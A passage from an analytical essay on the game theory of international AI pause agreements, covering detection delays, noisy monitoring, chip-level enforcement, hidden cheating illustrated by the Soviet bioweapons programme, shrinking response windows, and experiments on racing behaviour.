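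If detection is slow enough, stopping first is never worth it. In one of the paper's examples, the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard is 1, and the rates at which profit responds to a developer's own and its rival's technology are 0.5 and 0.25. Racing until disaster is then an equilibrium if the average detection delay is longer than fifteen units of time. With shorter delays, the developers always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first. The longer the average delay, the further they may go past the point where they would have stopped if detection were instant.

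Faster news can make things worse if the developers don't trust each other. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. With the other numbers unchanged, the two can still stop together on an agreed date if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, because it is dangerous to keep racing while waiting for proof that the other has stopped. With somewhat faster news, waiting is less dangerous, so each waits for the other, and racing until disaster is the only equilibrium. Stopping becomes possible again when the average delay falls below about 0.56, since a developer that stops first can then expect a quick response.

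The developers in this example distrust each other so much that a treaty between them would be unlikely anyway. But the same problem could arise on the first day of an agreement, when each government would prefer the other to shut down its data centres first. Inspectors already in place on both sides could confirm that both stopped at the same time.

Better information may also fail to sustain restraint late in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a lagging developer that sees its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. The paper suggests combining verification with an arrangement to share the gains.

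### Reacting too often

Governments should check constantly and respond at once if monitoring is perfect, but quick reactions have a drawback of their own when monitoring is noisy.

Pearce and colleagues showed in 1991 that players can find it harder to cooperate if they receive noisy information sooner or can act on it more often. One reason is that evidence from a longer period can support a better test. Suppose the states in the running example have a discount factor of 0.99, inspectors report once a year instead of every six months, and the states punish only if both halves of the year produced an alarm. Honest states would then be punished about once in 400 years.

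As with the earlier rule that required two alarms in a row, cheating once adds little to the risk of triggering punishment, so the punishment has to be severe, about thirteen years of racing. Honest states still lose about 0.028 per period to false alarms, half the 0.056 they would lose under the best rule based on six-monthly reports, but only patient states can use this method.

The inspectors must also keep the mid-year result secret, because releasing it would weaken the agreement even if it accurately reported what the monitors had seen. A state that learned the first half had produced no alarm would know that it could not be punished that year, and it could cheat freely in the second half.

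*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) proves a more extreme result for two firms that sell the same product. As in Green and Porter's cartel, the firms see only a noisy price that depends on their total output. As they become able to adjust output more and more often, their best collusive profit falls to what they would earn by competing. Payments between the firms don't help, because the price doesn't show which of them cheated.

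In one numerical example, full collusion would raise profits by 12.5%, but firms that can adjust their output 100 times a year can gain at most 1.5% from colluding.

A short observation contains very little information. A firm gains little by cheating for one day, so a small threat is enough to deter it. But one day's cheating has an even smaller effect on the price, relative to that day's noise. To deter cheating every day, the firms have to react to weak evidence, so they make many more mistakes over a year.

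The same thing could happen to states that monitor computing. Suppose that a full year of cheating would shift the inspectors' average reading by two standard deviations, and that a state loses ten times as much from a punishment as it gains from a year of cheating. The states judge each period separately and set the alarm threshold as high as they can while still deterring one period of cheating.

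| How often the states judge the evidence | False alarms per century |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.05 |
| Once a month | 2 |
| Once a week | 7 |
| Once a day | 23 |

The instruments are equally good in every row of the table. Judging compliance frequently weakens restraint more than the table shows, because false alarms also make the agreement less valuable, so the states have less to lose by cheating.

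If the parties judge the evidence very rarely, a cheat gains more before anyone responds, so the best frequency lies somewhere between very often and very rarely. In a laboratory experiment for *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had participants play a repeated market game and varied how long they had to wait before changing their output. Reacting quickly is supposed to help people collude, but this advantage disappeared when price information was noisy.

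### Quick discovery and slower judgement

Governments can shorten the detection lag without reacting to every reading. A shorter lag reduces the head start a violator can build and does not change the strength of the evidence. But if governments judge each day's data separately, the evidence for each judgment is too weak to act on.

The effect of quick reactions also depends on the kind of evidence. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result applies to information that arrives continuously, like a fluctuating price. Pearce and colleagues studied sudden events. If the events are signs of cheating, players can react quickly and still sustain some cooperation. If they are signs of good behaviour, quick reactions make cooperation impossible, because players have to punish when no event occurs, and a short period without one is very weak evidence of cheating.

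The discovery of an unregistered data centre is a sudden sign of cheating, and governments could respond as soon as inspectors confirmed it. Small changes in electricity use or in estimates of training compute are more like a noisy price. A monitoring body could collect these data continuously and give both governments a judgement at fixed intervals. An occasional clean inspection is a sign of good behaviour, and a government shouldn't treat a few weeks without one as a violation.

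The interval between judgements would have to be shorter than the critical lag, or a cheat could build a decisive lead between reports. Short intervals are easier to maintain when a single reading clearly shows a violation. Dean and Larsen's proposal that companies publish their computing use every two weeks would suit frequent judgements, as long as governments didn't retaliate over each small discrepancy.

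According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, the lysine cartel similarly adopted monthly sales reports after failing to maintain a target price, because members could not tell from a fall in the price who was responsible.

### Chips that enforce the limit

States could try to make violations physically harder instead of detecting them sooner. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a security processor attached to each AI chip that could prove to other states what the chip had been used for. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all, or a large share, of the participating states.

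Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement is probably more stable if chips only report violations than if they block them, because a state that discovers cheating needs to be able to respond. Under an agreement based on verification alone, it can immediately use its own chips without restriction. Under hardware enforcement, a state that had bypassed the controls would be racing against a rival whose chips were still restricted. If changing the rules required every state's signature, the cheating state could also refuse to sign the update that would lift its rival's restrictions.

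They use a simple model to compare the agreements. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth more, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The first state to cheat starts a race that it has some chance of winning. If winning is worth 1.5 and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains by cheating first only if its chance of winning is at least 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Quick detection and an immediate response keep the first cheater's chance of winning close to 50%, which helps the agreement survive.

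This argument depends on how a state gets around the hardware. If it has to tamper with chips one at a time, a large violation would take a long time to prepare, and hardware enforcement would delay the cheating state more than its rival. If a software flaw unlocks many chips at once, the cheating state could gain a large lead before its rival was free to respond. Aarne and Petrie think such a flaw is hard to rule out.

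Aarne and Petrie also say hardware enforcement would be more stable if a state could gain a decisive advantage by briefly breaking the rules, because its rival's response would come too late to matter. With nearly instant verification, the state would have to gain that advantage within hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. But governments have no such verification today, and a detection lag of months would leave far more time for a decisive advance.

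Verification alone would also leave every state with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, all the states could switch to forbidden work at once. Aarne and Petrie point out that the prospect of such a dangerous race might discourage cheating. But the race would also make an accidental collapse much worse.

Their model has no false alarms, a serious omission because they value verification for letting a state respond immediately. A government that dropped its own limits after every suspicious reading would react too often, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz's firms do. Chips that kept enforcing the rules while inspectors investigated would prevent a hasty response. States could combine the two approaches by having the hardware enforce the limit until a neutral inspector confirmed a violation, then release the victim's chips. The victim would be safer from a one-sided breach,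 but the release mechanism would be an obvious target for any state that wanted to escape the limit.

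## Gains from hidden cheating that cannot be reversed

In January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and the debate was mostly about how to detect secret ones. Iklé argued that detection alone was not enough, because a state that expects to be caught will still cheat if it also expects to come out ahead after its rival responds.

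Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, distinguished two kinds of military response to a violation. The injured state can restore the position that would have existed without the agreement, for example by resuming its own tests, or it can go further and leave the violator worse off. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé doubted that restoration would deter anybody. A cheat gains if nobody notices, and otherwise the two sides are back where they started ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). Going further would deter better, but the injured state would have to pay for more weapons and accept a more dangerous arms race. Iklé also thought it might hold back to protect policies it cared about more.

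### When the next round does not start afresh

In the running example, restoration is enough to deter cheating because the race after an alarm starts with no side ahead. But a real state that had raced in secret would keep the chips it bought, the models it trained and whatever its researchers learned.

Suppose that six months of secret racing gives the cheating state a lead worth 0.1 in every later period, whatever the two states do next. Those later payoffs are worth 0.9 today, so the gain from cheating rises from 0.5 to 1.4. Deterring it now takes five periods of racing after an alarm instead of two, and the average value the states keep falls from 0.92 to 0.84. If the lead is worth more than about 0.25 per period, even permanent racing after an alarm does not deter cheating.

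Patience makes hidden cheating harder to deter when the lead it produces is permanent. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threat of permanent racing fails once the lead is worth more than about 0.07 per period. A patient state gives more weight to the lead because it lasts forever, whereas a false alarm will eventually end cooperation even if no one cheats.

The theorems showing that sufficiently patient players can cooperate do not cover such cases. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, study games in which the players' actions change the situation they face next. They note that the known theorems for these games exclude games with permanent situations that have different payoffs, such as one state being ahead for good. In one of their examples, the second player can get as much as 0.5 if the discount factor is 0.5, 0.71 or another number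 in an infinite sequence that approaches 1. At every value in between, that player gets nothing, so the better outcome repeatedly becomes possible and then impossible as the players become more patient.

### A violation hidden for eighteen years

The Soviet Union built up a forbidden stock of weapons and knowledge under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons. An early British draft had also banned research and provided for verification. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to slides from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and declared in 1975 that it had no biological weapons. Between those years, it started a new programme that used genetic engineering to make known diseases more dangerous. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Alibek, a former deputy director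 of the programme, describes more than forty sites.

An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk raised an alarm in 1979. The Carter and Reagan administrations questioned Moscow about it six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the questions were harming the treaty and détente. Boris Yeltsin later admitted that the anthrax came from an accident at a military laboratory, as the Jamestown Foundation recounts.

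Much stronger evidence arrived in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main institutes, defected. The American and British governments responded much as Iklé had predicted. They complained privately in May 1990 and asked to settle the matter quietly, partly because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev. Moscow denied everything. Alibek took the draft denial to a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, who told him that "none of what is written here is true".

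Russia admitted the violation in 1992 and promised access to its military laboratories. American and British visits to other sites confirmed the suspicions. But Russian negotiators demanded agreed rules for every visit and access to American military medical laboratories abroad, and the process had ended by 1996. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who call the present position "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" because outsiders do not know what three military sites have done since 1992. Russia denies having a biological weapons programme, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

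CISSM counts eighteen years of successful cheating. Soviet leaders seem to have worried about inspectors even before the defection. In November 1986 the Politburo was planning to destroy its stocks because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign visitors to its sites. The military destroyed the stocks and the machines for filling weapons between 1989 and 1991, but research continued, and nobody could destroy what the scientists had learned.

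It is doubtful that the Soviet Union gained much from its secret biological weapons programme. Its stocks contained only older, unmodified germs, its means of delivery were weak, and historians still do not know how it planned to use the weapons. The programme probably never gave Moscow a lead that the United States could not answer with nuclear weapons. A secret AI project might produce a more useful advantage in much less time.

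### How a pause shortens the response window

The economist Li Gan modelled this danger in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the model, two countries agree to pause AI development while one is six months ahead. The leader has just built AI that can automate machine learning engineering. The leader would need another eighteen months at full speed to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

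If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower catches up in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader's more advanced work, which Gan calls diffusion. If its own research closes a units of the gap each month and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap G remains, the follower draws level after this many months:

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

Here a is research speed and δ is the rate of diffusion, though elsewhere these letters stand for the false alarm rate and the discount factor. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because the follower has less left to learn. If diffusion initially contributes four times as much as the follower's own research, catching up with a leader that has stopped takes about twice as long as the original lead. A leader six months ahead could therefore stop for about a year before losing its place.

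The full model also includes growing computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles each year. Both countries may keep buying chips during the pause. A follower that started cheating after two years would do its own research four times as fast as one that started on the first day. It would draw level in 5.74 months, compared with 8.61 if it had started after one year and 12 if it had started immediately, although the visible gap between the countries would be the same in each case.

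Gan defines the response window as the time available to discover and answer a secret advance. It equals the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, and the restart time is zero in the main example. A treaty could account for a fixed detection lag once, at signing, but the response window keeps shrinking even if both parties comply.

### What deterrence costs

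Each government has one of four payoffs, before it pays for monitoring.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan builds these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to a country and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The probability of a catastrophe that destroys all of this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) - 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, advancing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

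A cheat that its rival discovers in time ends up in a race worth 1.0, and one that escapes gets 3.2. Compliance is worth 2.5. The chance of timely detection that makes cheating no better than complying is therefore:

(3.2 - 2.5)/(3.2 - 1.0) = 32%

The threshold is this low because a country gains only 0.7 from cheating undetected but loses 1.5 if its rival catches it. Still, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government might find that risk intolerable, and it could not afford to reduce it much. The model measures monitoring by its intensity m, the expected number of findings per month while a country is cheating, and monitoring costs each country 27 times m. Cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, but each gains only 1.5 from the pause. If both spent that entire gain on monitoring, they would still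 miss half of all breakouts.

Deterring cheating requires a monitoring intensity of at least 0.383 divided by the response window in months, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. Neither country will accept an intensity above 1.5/27, or about 0.056, because the burden of monitoring would then exceed the value of the pause. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least about 6.89 months.

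| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Intensity needed | Payoff after monitoring costs | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

A country can always get a payoff of 1 by refusing the agreement and racing. Cooperation therefore fails in month 18.9, when the window reaches the critical length. Inspectors could still deter cheating in month 24, but neither government would think it worthwhile.

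How long cooperation holds depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until month 31.8. After that, so little of the planned three-year pause would remain that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the critical window would be 13.8 months, which is longer than the window on the first day, so no agreement could begin. If restarting took two months, cooperation would hold only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. The length of the race matters much less. If a full-speed race took 36 months instead of 18, cooperation would hold until month 19.1.

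### Rivals that are nearly equal

A rival that relies mainly on diffusion slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with plenty of chips and good researchers of its own does not. The closer the two countries are in computing power or capability, the less time each has to respond, as Gan's variations on the example show.

| Position of the two countries | Response window at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation holds |
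|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, 81% of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months apart, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months apart, equal computing power, no diffusion | 4.4 | Never |
| Level, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Level, and a twelve-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Level, and an eighteen-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

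If the countries are level, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately. The last three rows therefore measure the window as the time a cheat needs to build a lead that its rival cannot counter. Deterring a follower that has as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Cheaper monitoring helps most in this case. Halving its cost lowers the critical window to 3.45 months, so an agreement with that follower could at least start.

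Widening the US lead over China before a pause would lengthen the window. But it could also make the United States more likely to win an open race, which would raise China's temptation to break out. In the model, if the leader would win 55% of strategic control in a race instead of half, cooperation ends in month 10.8 instead of 18.9. The model doesn't connect these two effects, so it can't be used to determine which would be larger.

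### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guided the national payoffs, and a modest change to them could prevent any agreement from starting. This would happen if a successful breakout were worth more than about 3.9 instead of 3.2. The catastrophe risks in the game are also much milder than those in the paper's own simulations, where racing ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a completed three-year pause followed by development cuts this to 2.3%. With the simulated risks, cooperation is possible only between month 6.1 and month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that a country would rather let its rival advance than restart its own programme, so it cannot credibly threaten to respond. The threat becomes credible later because safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous.

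The game also models each review as a single decision, in which a government either pauses or advances, and once it advances it cannot stop. Gan suggests that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, since a government that cheated would also lose the later agreements. But they could also make it harder. The model values the pause at 2.5 at every review, even though it implies that the pause will collapse in month 19. If governments foresaw the collapse and valued the pause at 2.3, the critical window would rise to 10.9 months, and cooperation would fail within the first four months.

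Findings in the model are always true, and both countries see them. Suppose instead that false findings occurred at the running example's rate of 5% every six months, and that each one restarted the race. The chance of true detection needed for deterrence would still be 32%, since a false finding is as likely against a country that cheats as against one that doesn't. But the pause would be worth less to both countries, so they would pay for less monitoring, and cooperation would end around month 13. It would presumably end even sooner if one government could not show its evidence to the other. The model also includes only the monetary cost of monitoring and leaves out the secrets that monitoring might expose.

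The most questionable assumption is that a temporary lead is decisive. The game treats the leader as beaten once the follower passes its frozen capability. In the same calibration, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full three years, the leader still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. After overtaking, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same point. If only finishing first mattered, cheating would give the follower no decisive advantage. The model therefore fits a world in which a state could exploit a short lead before the race ended, perhaps through cyberattacks or new weapons.

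The leader might cheat as well. Gan assumes that the follower would always have twelve months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If growing computing power shortens that window too, cooperation ends in month 12.4, so the exact dates are of little use to a negotiator. The shrinking window is a more robust result, because it depends only on research speeding up as chips accumulate.

### Limits on the stock itself

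Governments could make the window shrink more slowly by limiting the growth of computing power during a pause. If computing power doubled once a year instead of every six months, with the same payoffs, the window in Gan's equations would start at 13.3 months and stay above the critical length until about month 42. If growth stopped completely, the window would stay at about fifteen months throughout the pause.

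Plan A would use tradable permits to cap growth at one doubling a year, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox. Growth that slow would make a large difference, but Plan A's pause would run for five years, and on these numbers the agreement would still need cheaper monitoring to last that long.

A cap applies only to the chips that inspectors know about. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the plan's inspectors would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres. A state that secretly held all of the missing 1.5% might have roughly enough for a breakout. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research at the start of the pause needs computing power equal to only 1.7% of the leader's, because most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Tracking new chips from the factory would at least keep the hidden stock from growing,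 so the window would not shrink every month.

Ordinary computers could become a loophole if their production grew quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), governments under Plan A would wait until production was on course to double, then limit sales, require designs that cannot train AI, or do both.

Knowledge is much harder to limit because data and algorithms are easy to copy, as the UN brief on verification notes. Better algorithms found during a pause would shorten the window just as more chips would. The leader can slow the follower's learning by protecting its own research. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it only to 13.5.

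Two rival states could also agree to destroy chips, but neither would want to go first, because it could not get its chips back if the other then refused to destroy any. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies games in which players can increase their cooperation but never reduce it. The best the players can do is cooperate a little more at each step, so that each always has more to gain from the other's next step. When payoffs change smoothly, cooperation never reaches the level that would be best for both. Even this gradual approach may require accurate monitoring. *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring* (Guéron, 2015) adds a tiny amount of smooth noise to the monitoring in a similar game and finds that the approach fails. Destroying chips in front of inspectors, who can count them exactly, would avoid most of that noise.

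Gan proposes adding matched safety research to the agreement. The follower would commit to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors would verify this. In the simulations, this lowers the risk of catastrophe after a three-year pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so the critical window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44 and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

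The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%. Gan also assumes that safety research does not speed up the development of more capable AI. If methods for making models reliable also made them better at research, the shared programme would shorten the window it was meant to protect.

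## Restraint when a breakthrough seems close

Every punishment described so far lies in the future, so it deters only a government that expects the rivalry to continue. A breakthrough could end the rivalry by giving one state lasting dominance or by leading to a disaster that destroys whatever the two were competing for. Gan's pause fails in month 19 because faster research shortens the response window. Even if the window stays long, the belief that the rivalry will soon end can undermine an agreement.

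### A shorter future

Suppose that in every six-month period there is a chance h that a breakthrough ends the game, whatever the two states do. A payoff due next period then arrives only with probability 1 - h, and the running example's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9(1 - h). The formula for the lowest workable detection rate gives the highest h that an agreement can survive. For a detection rate of 0.5:

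0.5 = 0.075 + 0.5(1 - δ)/δ, so δ = 0.54 and h = 1 - 0.54/0.9 = 40%

A well-monitored agreement can therefore survive a widespread belief that a breakthrough is probably less than a year away. With a detection rate of 0.15, the same calculation gives a limit of about 3.4% per period, or an average wait of about fifteen years. States that can barely detect cheating must expect a long future together to keep cooperating, so even a fairly distant breakthrough can undermine their agreement.

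An uncertain end harms the agreement less than a known one, because a known end would act as a final round and unravel cooperation from the start. A treaty with a fixed expiry date and no prospect of renewal has the same weakness.

### A larger prize

The approach of a breakthrough also raises the reward for cheating, because a few months of secret racing may decide who gets there first. Suppose that racing alone for one period raises a state's chance of winning a breakthrough in that period from 50% to 75%, and that winning is worth 10 more than losing. The gain from cheating, g, is then no longer 0.5 but 0.5 + 2.5h. The condition for deterrence becomes:

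d ≥ a(1 + g) + g(1 - δ)/δ

The table compares the two cases, assuming that an alarm leads to permanent racing.

| Detection rate | Highest tolerable h if only the future shrinks | The same risk over two years | Highest tolerable h if the prize also grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 87% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 66% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 38% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 3.4% | 13% | 1.9% |

With the larger prize, an agreement can survive only about half as much risk. The figure of 10 is arbitrary, and a government that expected permanent dominance might put it much higher.

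Economists have studied a temporary version of this temptation in cartels. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) describes a market where demand changes at random each period and every firm sees how strong it is before setting a price. If three firms share the market, one that slightly undercuts the others takes all the sales and roughly triples its profit for that period, so it gains most in a boom. The punishment is competition in every later period. The profit this takes from the firm depends on average future demand, which today's boom does not change. Above a certain level of demand, the temptation to undercut the monopoly price therefore becomes too strong for the punishment to deter.

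The cartel can avoid collapse at that point by lowering its price until undercutting is no longer profitable. The stronger the demand, the lower the price has to be. If the firms can choose only between the monopoly price and full competition, they compete whenever demand is high. Green and Porter's cartel, by contrast, has price wars when demand is unexpectedly weak.

An earlier version of the paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), cites evidence from American railways in the 1880s, carmakers in the 1950s and the cement industry, where prices tended to fall when the economy was strong. Ellison later found that railway price wars were somewhat more likely after heavy traffic, which is weak evidence for the same pattern.

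Two governments could copy the cartel by relaxing their limit when temptation is greatest. In the running example, two periods of racing after an alarm impose an expected loss of about 0.71 on a government that cheats. If the gain from cheating rose to 1 for a single period, the agreement would break, but a looser limit that brought the gain below 0.71 would save it. The analogy is imperfect because a boom passes and leaves the cartel's future as valuable as before, whereas a nearby breakthrough both raises the prize and leaves less time to benefit from cooperation. A looser limit might also bring the breakthrough closer.

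### Power that is about to shift

A state that expects to fall behind has its own reason to act early. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) argues that because war destroys wealth, there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fight if one of them is about to become much stronger, because nothing will hold the rising state to a promise not to use its new strength to demand more. Knowing this, the declining state may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

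Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. In the simplest case, two very patient states go to war if:

(shift in the chance of winning) × (share of value that survives a war) > (share that the war destroys)

If war destroyed a fifth of what the states were dividing, a shift in power of more than 25 percentage points would be enough to make preventive war worthwhile. If it destroyed half or more, no shift could be large enough, which is somewhat reassuring for nuclear powers. But if a state could protect its present position by sabotage that destroyed only 5% of the value, a shift of just over five points would be enough to make sabotage worthwhile.

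The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Powell discusses an earlier model by James Fearon in which states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength, so each concession leads to further demands. The states fight only if a small concession can shift the balance of power sharply. Access to advanced chips resembles such territory, and gradual gains in AI would be easier to bargain over than a sudden breakthrough.

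Better monitoring does not solve this problem. The states in Powell's model know everything about each other and still fight, because they cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. An accurate inspection report that one side was six months from a decisive system could hasten the breakdown of cooperation.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, applies similar ideas to the United States and China. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. In Root's one-round game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds decisive "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry less stable.

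Surprisingly, repetition makes matters worse, even though it normally makes restraint possible. This can happen if gains carry over from one round to the next, because an early loss then weakens a state in every later round. The result is therefore a reason to worry about lasting advantages rather than repetition itself.

A government planning a pre-emptive strike also has to know when to launch it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, argues that intelligence is unlikely to be reliable enough for this and that there is no obvious threshold for an attack. That makes deliberate pre-emption less likely, but it also leaves a frightened government with no agreed threshold to wait for before attacking.

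### Stopping for good

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine the difficulty of arranging such a pause, using a model in which a developer that stops can never restart.

If two developers can each see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which the risk of disaster outweighs the proportional gain in profit from advancing alone. Past that point, a developer racing alone would choose to stop. Its rival knows this, so the rival can stop first and expect the other to follow immediately.

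With delayed news, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium, in the paper's example once the average delay exceeds fifteen units of time. The formula behind that figure shows how the two ways a race might end pull in opposite directions:

longest average delay = (λ - α + β)/(rα)

Here λ is the risk of disaster while anyone is racing, α and β measure how profit responds to a developer's own technology and its rival's, and r is the discount rate. The risk that an outside event, such as a third party's breakthrough, might end both developers' profits whether or not they race makes stopping harder, because it adds to the discount rate. If this risk doubles r from 0.1 to 0.2, the longest tolerable delay falls from 15 units to 7.5. If λ doubles instead, the longest tolerable delay rises to 35, because stopping would prevent the disaster.

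Faster news cannot fully replace trust. In the same example, if each developer thinks there is less than about a 5% chance that its rival would ever stop, both race until disaster no matter how quickly news travels.

The results also depend on the assumption that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if developers could restart, the threat of resuming might support an earlier stop, but it could also sustain a race beyond the limit that applies when stopping is permanent. Most proposed AI pauses are reversible, so the clean result for instant monitoring does not carry over to them.

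### When the danger is shared

A breakthrough that frightens both governments can make restraint easier. In the running example, suppose that racing while the other side holds back might cause a disaster with a payoff of -10. A 2.6% chance of this would cut the gain from cheating from 0.5 to 0.2. With a detection rate of 0.15, the agreement could then survive a 23% chance per period that a breakthrough ends the game, compared with 3.4% without the risk of disaster.

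Other models give similar results. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries choosing between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Both tend to accelerate if they think the advantage of being first exceeds the risk. If they think the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root similarly finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes shared risks that build up over time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough hazard removes the need for threats.

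This works only if holding back reduces the danger. *Racing to Ruin* considers a variation in which the risk stays at the highest level anyone has reached, even after both developers stop. A developer then compares the growth rate of its profit with the increase in hazard from another step, divided by the sum of the existing hazard and the discount rate. If another step would raise the hazard by 0.1, and the existing hazard and the discount rate are both 0.1, the ratio is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5, just enough to stop a developer whose profit grows at a rate of 0.5. If the existing hazard were 0.3, the ratio would be only 0.25 and the developer would continue. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. Governments that thought dangerous systems could no longer be recalled might reason the same way.

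The two sides must also fear the same thing. A leader who expects the new system to be controllable thinks mainly about the potential gains, and a rival who is terrified of it gains nothing by holding back alone.

### How people and language models race

Experiments can show how people behave under this kind of pressure, though not yet how governments do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to act as rival companies. Every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more whatever the rival did.

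After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front won a prize of 100, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

The experiment did not confirm what the researchers had predicted in advance. People chose Unsafe about equally often when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They chose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. (One caption in the paper states the reverse, but the test statistics and regressions agree on this direction.)

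The rival's behaviour mattered more. Among 338 participants, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just chosen it. Falling behind also seemed to matter, as the title suggests, but the evidence is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, an effect that was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those in front were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these patterns as exploratory.

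The game also differs from an arms-control problem. Two players who both chose Unsafe earned more per round than two who both chose Safe, and any setback hurt only the winner, so the players had no shared disaster to avoid. The experiment supports the idea that people match a rival's risk-taking. It does not test whether people cooperate less when the end is nearer, because the chance of the race ending did not change after the fifth round.

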